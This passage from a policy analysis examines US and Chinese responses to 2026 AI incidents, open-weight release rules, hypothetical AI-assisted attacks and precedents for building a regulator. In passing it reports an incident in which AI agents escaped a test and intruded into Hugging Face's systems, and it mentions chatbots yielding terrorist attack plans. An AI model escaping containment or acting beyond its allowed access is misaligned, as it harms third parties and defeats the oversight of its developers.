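On the same day, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass a different bill, which would create an AI safety board. He sought unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if even one senator objects. Warner's office said that Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz may have objected because he was leading a rival effort, or he may simply have disliked the bill. Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and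 customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate. The Senate then left Washington until after the election.

### The White House Accord

President Trump had a different response ready that day. He and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's new name for AI. The document is short. Mascellino lists the four layers of controls that it asks of companies:

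1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after deployment. They cover hacking and biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
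4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord fits the Hugging Face incident better than a release standard would, because it covers models still in training. It also goes further than the 2023 pledges, which did not involve auditors of a company's controls or a committee of its board. But it is a voluntary pledge, the weakest of the four degrees of bindingness. It creates no legal duty, and the four layers give no one outside a company the power to stop a release. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

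The accord is particularly weak on open-weight models. Amazon, which published the leading American open-weight model two months later, did not sign it, and neither did DeepSeek or Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. The six signatories do include Meta and Nvidia, which have both published weights, but the accord's four layers do not distinguish between publishing a model's weights and offering it as a service.

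Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord asks for independent auditors without defining who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding auditor and another a lenient one, and both would have kept their promise. An auditor might even judge controls it had helped design. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would benefit from strict qualifications, but the objection is sound. The Illinois law at least forbids a financial interest between developer and auditor.

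The White House filled in part of the timetable on December 3. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that the six companies agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies are supposed to choose their auditors a month before the deadline for settling what those auditors will check. Still, the dates make it easier to hold the companies to their promise, because everybody will be able to see if one has no auditor in January. The Illinois law does not require audits until 2028, so the accord could produce the first audits sooner.

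### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". His company was also circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require the organizations that evaluate models to have a license, and the government could block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

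In the Senate negotiators' version, the government could block a release and the company would have to go to court to undo the decision. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to go to court first. This difference could decide the outcome for open weights, because a ruling that comes after the developer publishes them cannot bring them back. "Imminent" is also a difficult standard to meet for a model that nobody has misused yet.

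The draft seems more cautious than Anthropic's June proposal, which would have let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Two days after that proposal, the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw two models, which may have made requiring a court's approval look more attractive. This is a guess about motives, but the reason would be defensible, since an administration could also use a power to block releases to punish a particular company.

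The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

### China's draft controls and Moonshot's restraint

In mid-October the Chinese government proposed export controls that could affect open-weight models more directly than anything in Congress. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, the draft would ban the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious software and restrict the export of AI tools for finding security vulnerabilities. The draft's stated reason is the danger to critical infrastructure, defense industries and core government systems.

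The draft's effect depends on whether officials define these tools narrowly, as products built for hacking, or broadly enough to include any general model that is good at finding vulnerabilities. Under the broad definition, publishing such a model's weights for foreigners to download might count as exporting it. If it did, China would have a binding rule on the releases that its registration system mostly doesn't regulate. The draft was still open for public comment in late October.

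A few days after the proposal, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed hacking-related data from the model's training data. The company said it did not want to publish a model that was better at hacking than the best existing models. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the model scored 81.0 percent, while a similar version without these precautions scored 90.5 percent. Moonshot then published the weights as planned.

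This is probably the clearest case in 2026 of an open-weight developer giving up some capability for safety when no law required it. Leaving out the data also makes sense for a model that the company cannot recall. Others can easily remove refusals added at the end of training, but they would have to teach the model a skill it never learned, which takes data, money and expertise.

The effect was modest, however. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives the predecessor's score as 33 percent, so Moonshot's "restrained" model scored more than twice as high as the last one anybody could download. Moonshot's promise also doesn't bind other companies. And because Moonshot promised only not to go beyond the best existing models, it can publish a more dangerous model every time a competitor releases a more capable one.

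Moonshot may have had the draft controls in mind, since removing hacking data would be a good way to prepare for them. But it is unlikely to have begun the work because of them, since training a model of that size takes much longer than a few days.

ChinaTechNews reported on October 20 that the United States had ordered its federal agencies to ban DeepSeek. Such a ban may protect government data, but it does not stop criminals from downloading the model.

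### Why no release standard followed

By December 5, 2026, the incidents had not led to a binding federal release standard. This is only weak evidence that they won't, because just four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's admission. At the same point after the 2003 blackout, the energy bill had recently failed in the Senate, and Congress did not pass the law for more than another year and a half. Even the offshore drilling rule, which was nearly finished before Deepwater Horizon, took six months. The packaging rule after the Tylenol murders and the first pipeline directive came much faster, but the agencies that issued them did not need Congress to act.

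Attention rose, and for about three weeks in September a policy window seemed open. Solender observes that the parties now cooperate on large bills most often in a crisis. His examples from 2021 and 2022 are an infrastructure law, a law supporting semiconductor manufacturing and a gun safety law. Two of these mainly spent money, which is easier to agree on than restricting an industry.

One likely reason the bills did not advance is that few people could see any harm. There were no deaths or physical destruction to keep Congress's attention on the subject. The Colonial Pipeline attack killed nobody either, but drivers in several states noticed the fuel shortages. OpenAI's agents harmed another technology company, Hugging Face, which quickly forgave OpenAI and did not ask for limits on releasing models. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to fight off the intrusion, and its co-founder Thomas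 Wolf told the Associated Press that the attack had strengthened his belief in wide access to open models.

Competition with China gave opponents a reason to wait. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that Congress should "not smother American innovation". On September 14, Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax and wrote that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. China proposed its export controls a month later, which weakens the competition argument, at least for hacking. Trump also seems to resist new legal duties more than government intervention in general. His administration had shut down two of Anthropic's models in June, even though doing so hurt an American company.

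The dispute over state laws is a weaker explanation for this failure. Proposals to override those laws have divided Congress and safety groups, and the Senate draft, the Trahan–Obernolte draft from June and Anthropic's bill would all have overridden at least some of them. But the Senate negotiators reportedly quarreled over who would test the models. The dispute over state laws may have contributed indirectly by making it harder for any bill to attract 60 votes.

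Senate procedure slowed legislation. Most bills need 60 of 100 votes, a single senator's objection can block an attempt to skip the usual steps, and the election left hardly any time. These constraints explain why a divided Senate did not act quickly, but not why it was divided. Thune, who decides which bills reach the floor, was one of the negotiators and could have found time for a vote if they had agreed in mid-September.

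The lack of an agreed text was probably a bigger obstacle than procedure. Before the blackout, utilities, consumers and the government had spent years settling on one version of the reliability law, and nobody had to renegotiate it afterwards. In September 2026 Congress had at least five separate efforts under way, and the one with the most powerful sponsors was the one without a published text. Kingdon's theory would predict trouble in this situation, because the problem had arrived while the proposed solutions were still incompatible.

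The incident also gave Congress little reason to regulate the publishing of weights, because it was an accident with two closed models. Agents had escaped from a test, so the natural responses were safer testing, which the accord promises, or an off switch, which Lieu wanted. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what Congress would do after an attacker used a downloaded model to cause a disaster.

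### Could the accord become law?

The signatories stated that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Amodei evidently hopes this will happen, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu interprets Sacks's remark as declaring the job done.

The optimistic view has good precedents. The utilities' voluntary grid rules and the oil industry's recommended practice on safety management both became compulsory. If the six companies write precise minimum standards in January and auditors spend a year applying them, a future Congress would have tested standards to adopt. The companies would also find it harder to argue that the requirements were impossible to meet.

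But the same precedents suggest that a voluntary arrangement can delay a binding one. The offshore safety rule came 19 years after the regulator deferred to an industry standard, and pipeline companies followed voluntary guidelines for 14 years. In each case, the practice became mandatory only after a disaster. The accord could easily delay binding rules too, because a senator who does not want to vote on AI can now say that the companies are dealing with it.

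The minimum standards due on January 31 will be an early sign of whether the AI companies' rules will be specific enough to enforce. The electricity industry found that many of its old rules were too vague to enforce, and had to rewrite them before anyone could be fined. If the AI companies' standards call only for "appropriate" controls, a law that adopted them would require very little. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

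## What kind of open-model incident would lead to binding release rules

The most prominent incidents of 2026 were accidents with closed models. Suppose instead that somebody deliberately caused a disaster with a downloaded model. For a binding release standard to follow, people would have to see the harm, and investigators would have to trace it to an open-weight model and show that the model made a difference to the attack. Lawmakers would have to blame the decision to publish the model. The law would also have to reach the developer, and a rule on release would have to offer some hope of preventing the next attack.

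Governments sometimes act before all of these conditions are met. But when one is missing, they are more likely to respond differently, such as by imposing new duties on the victims.

### Where the chain can break

Some harm never becomes visible, because companies often keep quiet about break-ins and many victims of fraud never learn how the criminal did it. Other harm is visible but familiar. Ransomware gangs have been locking hospitals' files for years, so one more attack may get only a few days of local coverage.

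Investigators would probably need the attacker's own computer to identify an open-weight model, because they would have no company records to consult. They may also have trouble establishing whose model it was. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reported that Hugging Face hosted about 7,000 models trained specifically to lack safeguards. An attacker who used one of them would rely on the work of at least two developers, and each could blame the other.

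Even if investigators have the computer, they must show that the attacker could not have managed nearly as well without the model. Researchers call the difference a model makes its "marginal risk". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) explains that measuring it requires an agreed baseline, which is often hard to establish. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. Other leading open models did about as well. If a terrorist had used gpt-oss-120b that month, OpenAI could have replied that several other models would have given similar help.

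People blame the attacker first, and often the victim next for poor security. The decision to publish the model is also fairly easy to blame, since a named company made it deliberately on a known date. But open release has powerful defenders. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from August 2026, more than a hundred companies signed a letter supporting open-weight AI in July 2026, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta.

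American law can reach those companies. It has much less hold over a Chinese developer with no American business, however angry Congress is.

Finally, a release rule can help only if someone can recognize the danger before release. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Test results also depend on which attacker the testers assume. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, including technical skill, subject knowledge, money and time, because a test with untrained volunteers is weak evidence of what a small team of chemists could do. A developer could therefore pass an honest test and still publish a model that later helps someone kill people. Congress might respond by demanding better tests, or it might lose faith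 in testing.

### What the first large attack might look like

In the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, a group including computer scientist Stephen Casper and terrorism researcher Antonia Juelich imagined that an attack had happened and asked which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments had made it possible. The paper ends with two fictional scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack.

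In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper explained that the group's threshold for a major attack, over 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, comes from AI laws like California's SB 53. Casper expects a very large attack to involve either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model.

This cautious forecast rules out only closed models with good safeguards, leaving open whether an attack is more likely to involve an open model or a badly protected closed one. The difference matters for release rules because the obvious remedy after an attack with a badly protected closed model would be better protection, which the developer could install the same week without anyone restricting the publication of weights.

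Casper said that one aim of the project was to speed up an informed discussion after an attack so that nobody could repeat the attack, and that recent events had not prompted the work. In Kingdon's terms, the group is adding to the policy stream before a policy window opens.

Other specialists think the first serious attack will be more ordinary. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, points out in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. Many of their attacks fail through incompetence and poor logistics, and a chatbot can help with both. The Boston Marathon bombing killed five people by Brobst's count, while the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168, and he attributes much of the difference to knowledge and planning. If AI made even a few attacks more like Oklahoma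 City, the death toll would be large without any new weapon.

There is decent evidence that attackers are trying to use AI. Police described the January 2025 bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) reports that former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, told her they had begun using AI years earlier. She also describes a November 2026 test in which congressional investigators got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI* mentions a Montreal teenager whom police arrested in August on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with AI's help.

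None of this establishes how much the chatbots contributed, and a viable plan is still far from an attack. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the overall effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", which seems the safest reading. But Brobst's argument about likelihood is convincing, and it weakens the case for expecting the first AI-assisted attack to produce a rule on open weights, because in the most likely attack the model would supply help that was also available from other chatbots and some books.

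### How far open models trail in hacking

Governments have measured hacking better than any other dangerous ability. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months. It tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, matched each with closed models that performed about as well, and compared release dates. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's finding that the gap is larger on long, multi-step attacks than on narrow tasks. Real intrusions tend to be long, so scores on short exercises probably understate how far open models lag.

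In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it "significantly below" the latest frontier models. One of the tests was ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. It gives credit for partial progress, and the highest achievement is getting the target computer to run any code the attacker chooses. The results come from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*:

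| Model | Overall score | Tasks on which it gained full control, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American closed models, average | 76.2% | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | Not reported |

Kimi K3 did better in another exercise and completed an attack on a simulated network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* cautions that the testers had built a route into the network, that no defenders were watching, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Conditions at a poorly staffed hospital may be similar at night, but the exercise does not show how often such an attack would succeed.

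The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a CAISI series going back to early 2025 in which both countries' models improve steadily and the Chinese ones stay behind. By December 2026, the July scores were somewhat out of date. Although Moonshot trained Kimi K3.1 Pro without hacking data, the model scored more than twice as high as its predecessor on the company's own test. Closed models had also improved, so the gap may not have narrowed.

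The two agencies published their assessment on July 23, a few days before Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights. Even if the results had been alarming, neither agency could have stopped the release.

### Four possible incidents

Whether an attack leads to a release rule depends on the details. The table applies the conditions to four hypothetical incidents from the US government's point of view.

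| Incident | Is the harm visible? | Can investigators trace the model and show that it mattered? | Who gets the blame? | Does American law reach the developer? | Could a release rule help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use a Chinese open-weight model to lock the files of a hospital chain | Yes, but it is familiar | Probably not, if they work from abroad | The gang and the hospitals' security | Hardly | Only with China's cooperation |
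| An amateur spreads a pathogen with advice from an altered American open-weight model | Yes | Quite possibly, if police seize his computer | The attacker, then the developer | Yes | Yes, if a test could have found the ability |
| A bomber plans an attack with several chatbots | Yes | They can trace the closed ones, but each contributed little | The attacker and the chatbot companies | Mostly | A little, though better refusals would help more |
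| Fraud using cloned voices and fake documents grows every year | Only in statistics | Rarely | Criminals, banks and phone companies | Sometimes | Hardly |

The hospital attack would most likely lead to new security duties for hospitals, as the Colonial Pipeline attack did for pipelines. Congress might also restrict Chinese models, but criminals abroad would ignore the restrictions.

If the attacker had used closed services, investigators would have plenty of records after the bombing, and these would probably draw attention to the companies' filters. Brobst wants AI companies to treat conventional weapons as seriously as biological ones and to help police identify dangerous accounts. A government that adopted his ideas would be regulating a service, which wouldn't affect people who ran open models at home. If the bomber had used an open model for one part of the plan, defenders of openness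 could point out that closed models had helped too.

Fraud might do more total damage than the other three incidents, but there is never a single day when everyone learns of the harm. It could still contribute to a law by making AI unpopular, which would make politicians less willing to defend developers after a dramatic incident.

Only the biological attack meets most of the conditions. The company is American and the attacker had no expertise. If his computer contained a copy of the model and a record of his questions, prosecutors could show what he had learned from it.

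### The odds of a rule after two of these attacks

Multiplying probabilities helps show how much each condition matters. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured anything like them. Each is the chance that a step happens if the earlier steps have.

| Step | Biological attack, American model | Hospital ransomware, Chinese model | First number divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
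| The harm dominates national politics for weeks | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Investigators identify the model and show that it mattered | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Lawmakers blame its publication, and American law can reach the developer | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| A release rule offers a plausible remedy, and the government adopts it | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Binding release standard | 0.35 | 0.06 | 5.8 |

Multiplying the probabilities of the four steps gives about 0.35 for the biological attack (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6) and 0.06 for the ransomware (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). Each ransomware step has a probability of at least 0.4, but the total is low because all four must happen.

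Blame and legal reach account for more of the difference between the two attacks' totals than any other step. Giving the ransomware attack the biological attack's estimate for that step alone would double its total to 0.12. Doing the same for the size of the harm would raise it only to 0.09. If these guesses are roughly right, the model's country of origin may matter more than a somewhat larger disaster.

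For the biological attack, the last step is the least likely. If lawmakers were certain to have a workable remedy and adopt it, the overall probability would rise from 0.35 to 0.58. Evidence about the model could also easily be lost. If the attacker destroyed his computer and this cut the second probability to 0.4, the overall probability would halve to about 0.17.

Hospital ransomware is also much more common than bioterrorism, which changes the comparison. If each ransomware attack had an independent 6 percent chance of leading to a rule, seven attacks would have a combined chance of 1 − 0.94⁷, or about 35 percent, the same as one biological attack. But the attacks would not be independent, because a Congress that ignored the first three might well have got used to them.

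The calculation probably understates the chance of some binding action, because it includes only one route. A frightened government might act without proof that a model contributed to the incident. The Food and Drug Administration regulated packaging without knowing who had poisoned the Tylenol, and the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models after only a warning.

Better estimates of the harm are possible. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, notes that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers could estimate the cost of an attack on a hospital chain, but they could only guess, like everyone else, whom Congress would blame.

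### What kind of rule?

Requiring models to meet a standard before release is only one way a government under pressure could respond. Brobst warns that a major attack could lead to rules on safety filters, compulsory data collection and surveillance, export controls, or limits on distributing models.

Industry standards would be the quickest form of binding rules. A disaster might make each open-weight developer's future depend on the conduct of the others, as happened to nuclear operators after Three Mile Island. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* argues that a single misuse "could end openness altogether", which would give careful publishers a strong reason to restrain careless ones. But they lack the means to do so, because there is no mutual insurer to raise a Chinese company's premiums, and no association can discipline the thousands of people who alter models and upload them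 again.

**Licensing** would come closest to a true release standard. On a visit to Congress in August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was open to mandatory testing before deployment but that the "right version matters a lot", according to notes in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*. He also called open source an important part of the ecosystem. These two positions may be hard to reconcile. Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests, finally satisfied officials about Anthropic's Fable 5. Anyone who runs an open model can leave such programs out. If a license required safeguards that users cannot remove, hardly any powerful open model could qualify, so the requirement could effectively ban open weights even if it didn't mention them.

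Developers might avoid this by leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Casper said in 2025 that carefully selecting the data makes a model roughly ten times as resistant to tampering. But the best techniques withstood at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining, which a determined attacker can easily exceed.

Export controls are attractive because they can begin without a new law. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". For an American model, an obvious chokepoint is before publication, while the weights are still on the company's computers, because there is little left to control afterwards. Only the Chinese government can act at that stage for a Chinese model, and its draft controls on hacking tools are the most relevant proposal so far.

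Astral Codex Ten expects a ban on publishing powerful models after the first serious AI-assisted crime. A ban would be simple to write and would work reasonably well against large American companies, which have offices and assets, but it would do nothing about copies already in circulation. It would also face opposition from the companies that signed the July letter and from many security teams and researchers who depend on open models.

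**Duties on hosting sites** seem underrated. A government that cannot regulate a Chinese developer can still regulate the American website that distributes its model and the cloud companies that run it for customers. Leicht expects officials to begin with government purchasing rules and quiet pressure on these companies, and eventually to require them to ask permission before hosting a model. The 7,000 models without safeguards would be an easy first target, since many can be found by searching for words like "uncensored". Their creators could easily rename them, and skilled criminals would get copies elsewhere. But the duty would bind a few identifiable firms and cost them little, much like the first directive to pipeline companies.

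The biological attack in the table would therefore more likely lead to a release standard, compulsory testing before publication, because the developer is American and testing addresses that kind of harm. The hospital attack would more likely lead to rules on purchasing and hosting, which could also be binding but are not release standards.

### Are rules too late once the weights are public?

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can recall a published model. A release standard adopted after a disaster therefore cannot remove the model that caused it, and on this view the standard punishes future developers for a danger that will remain anyway.

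A release rule is meant for the next model, although the objection is correct about the old one. The packaging rule also did not protect people who had already swallowed cyanide. Developers publish a better model every few months, and if each one makes attacks easier, blocking the next release still prevents harm.

How much harm a rule adopted after a disaster would prevent depends on the kind of attack. An old hacking model loses some of its value as defenders use newer models to find and fix the flaws it can exploit, if hospitals and others install the fixes. Instructions for growing a pathogen don't lose value this way, so if a model can already guide an amateur through the whole process, one release may be enough to make an attack possible. Later rules would mainly prevent quicker or deadlier versions of that attack. The claim that rules come too late is therefore strongest for biology,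 where a disaster also seems most likely to lead to rules.

Because open models lag behind closed ones, a government could treat a closed model's dangerous behavior as a warning and regulate before the weights of a similar model became public. If a closed model gained a dangerous hacking ability in January, open models would probably match it between May and August, on AISI's estimate. The Food and Drug Administration and the pipeline regulator acted fast enough to meet such a deadline. The offshore drilling rule took six months and might just have met it, but the grid law took two years and would have come too late.

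Because nobody can add protection after an open release, Tse and colleagues want developers to react to lower levels of dangerous ability in an open model than in a closed one. The American state laws use a single threshold for both, which leaves no extra safety margin for an open release, even though it can't be reversed.

### Would governments react at all?

Astral Codex Ten argues that a small AI-assisted attack, perhaps an anthrax mailing that kills two people, should come before a much larger one, and that the government would then "go into panic mode and ban everything." The post reasons that AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that most bioterrorists are incompetent. The median non-state biological attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. The post also argues that politicians dislike acting to prevent a disaster but love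 reacting to one. It therefore advises safety advocates not to use up their influence on restricting open models now.

The best counterargument, which the post itself raises, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while AI helps only a little. The first attempt could then be a catastrophe. The post argues in reply that AI would also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone would alarm people in time.

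Another problem with relying on a small warning is that the evidence against a model is weaker when the model contributed less. If a mailing killed two people where an unaided attacker would have killed one, nobody could tell that AI had made the difference. Police might find the attacker's conversations with a model, and newspapers would certainly print them, but the developer could say that the attacker would have carried out the attack anyway.

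Past misuse also gives little support to the idea that governments ban things in a panic. The Oklahoma City bombing still has not led to an enforceable federal rule on fertilizer sales. The Las Vegas bombing did not lead to a release standard, and neither did the Hugging Face incident, which the post gives as an example of the public's eagerness to react. Supporters of the post could fairly answer that these last two incidents did too little damage to test the theory.

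Leicht agrees that the government will act but expects a less dramatic process, in which officials overreach after each scare, retreat when companies protest, and leave some of the new restriction in place. This fits the events of June 2026 well. If he is right, open models could become much harder to obtain without Congress ever passing a release standard.

The evidence favors Leicht's version over a sudden ban, although a biological attack that killed many people would be unlike anything in the record. After the anthrax letters, the closest precedent, Congress tightened its control of laboratories but let the research continue.

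## Whether building the enforcement body before a crisis gives better rules

In 2026 several people proposed that the United States build an enforcement body for AI before a disaster makes one urgent. Their reasoning resembles Kingdon's argument that policy windows are short, so lawmakers take whatever is ready. The grid law fits this account because it reused a text that NERC's board had approved four and a half years before the blackout. The offshore drilling rule also fits, because regulators had proposed it before the spill.

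Both cases suggest that preparation helps a rule pass. They are weaker evidence that it makes the rule better, because bad drafts can also be prepared in advance. American drug and audit regulation provide two more tests, with mixed results.

### The 1938 drug law

In autumn 1937, the S. E. Massengill Company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. The company had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. It checked the flavor but not the toxicity, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. No federal law required a safety test. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

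A bill to replace the weak drug law of 1906 had been before Congress since 1933. Makers of patent medicines fought it, and legislators quarreled over which agency should police drug advertising. The opposition weakened after the deaths. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, about eight months after the first reports.

The bill pending in 1937 did not require manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Legislators added that requirement, which made the law famous, only after the deaths. It is probably the closest American precedent for a release standard. The old bill was useful mainly because legislators could attach the new requirement to it. The existing agency also helped, because the FDA already had chemists and inspectors when the requirement took effect on the day Roosevelt signed the law.

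The clause was weak because it let a company start selling if the FDA did not object within a fixed period, normally 60 days. Congress did not require explicit approval until 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. The federal testing that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 has a similar default.

### Sarbanes–Oxley and the audit regulator

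The energy trader Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, after its auditor had approved accounts that hid much of its debt. Audit firms had until then mostly policed themselves by reviewing each other's work. The Senate Banking Committee spent the next six months on a bill to create a regulator for them and approved it on June 18, 2002. A week later the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had misreported $3.8 billion of expenses. The Senate passed its bill 97 to 0, and President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on July 30, 35 days after WorldCom's admission.

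The bill was drafted after the Enron scandal but before WorldCom collapsed. The AI incidents of summer 2026 may turn out to have prompted work on legislation before a later crisis, as Enron did. However, the Senate committee had a finished text when WorldCom collapsed, while the senators negotiating over AI in September 2026 never published one.

The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, writes auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and can fine or bar them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget. Only two of the five members may be accountants. Most of the board's money comes from a fee on public companies, so the audit firms do not control its income.

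The PCAOB started from nothing, and the SEC declared it ready in April 2003, nine months after the law passed. NERC had decades of experience but needed 22 months after its own law to get enforceable standards. This counts against the claim that a body must exist before the crisis. Congress had given the SEC a deadline of 270 days, and the new board met it partly by temporarily adopting the profession's existing auditing standards. Usable standards and a firm deadline seem to have mattered more than an existing organization.

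The hurry caused trouble. William Webster, the SEC's first choice to chair the new accounting oversight board, resigned within three weeks of his appointment, after news that he had led the audit committee of a company facing fraud accusations. The SEC's own chairman also resigned, partly over the Webster appointment.

Still, the inspections seem to have worked. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with auditors in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Countries that allow inspections may differ in other ways, but this is better evidence of effectiveness than most regulators have.

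### Are laws made in a crisis bad laws?

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made the best-known case against such laws in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). She criticized the act's corporate governance rules, such as the requirement that only independent directors sit on audit committees and the ban on auditors selling most other services to the companies they audit. Most of the research she reviewed gave little reason to expect these rules to improve companies' performance or accounts, and Congress had barely debated them.

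Romano points out, however, that reformers had been promoting many of the rules for years and attached them to the bill when they got the chance. Congress adopted them because they were ready, and nobody had to show that they would have prevented Enron's collapse. Her argument is therefore as much a warning about prepared proposals as about panic.

Costs are also hard to judge in a hurry. The SEC expected the act's rules on checking internal controls to cost a company about $91,000 a year on average, but surveys of larger companies found first-year costs in the millions. Regulators later simplified the checks, and Congress exempted smaller companies from part of them. Romano wanted such rules to be optional, or to expire unless Congress renewed them.

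John Coffee of Columbia Law School replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that Congress passes serious financial reform only after a crisis. Investors are numerous and scattered, and each has little at stake, while banks and executives are well organized and lobby all the time. A crash briefly reverses this advantage. Coffee expected regulation to weaken again as the public lost interest, a pattern he called the "regulatory sine curve". He thought an expiry date would only give the industry a set time to kill the law.

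Both arguments are persuasive. Romano has evidence that particular rules were poor, and Coffee explains why waiting for a calmer moment usually means getting no rule. For AI, a sensible compromise would be to make the regulator permanent and let its technical rules expire. A threshold based on computing power will be out of date in a few years, but the regulator should keep its authority to test models.

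The audit regulator also had a legal defect. Only the SEC could remove a member of the PCAOB, and only for serious misconduct, while the president could not freely remove the SEC's commissioners. A small Nevada accounting firm that the PCAOB had criticized joined a lawsuit challenging this arrangement. After four years of litigation, the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) that the two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It struck down the limits on removing PCAOB members, so the SEC could dismiss them at will, and let the PCAOB continue operating.

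### Four proposals for an AI regulator

In the first of the 2026 proposals, made in April, Thomas wanted Congress to turn the Frontier Model Forum into a self-regulatory organization (SRO), with a board seat for every member and fees from the developers. By July, he had changed much of this in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Developers would elect a minority of the board, which would make it harder for one company to push rules that hurt its rivals. A levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the SRO.

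Google proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, in June. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* cites NERC and FINRA, the brokers' regulator, as models. Three weeks later Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan for a standards body. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Elon Musk and the heads of Microsoft and OpenAI praised the plan. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, adds that Hassabis wanted the body to be able to slow the industry if necessary.

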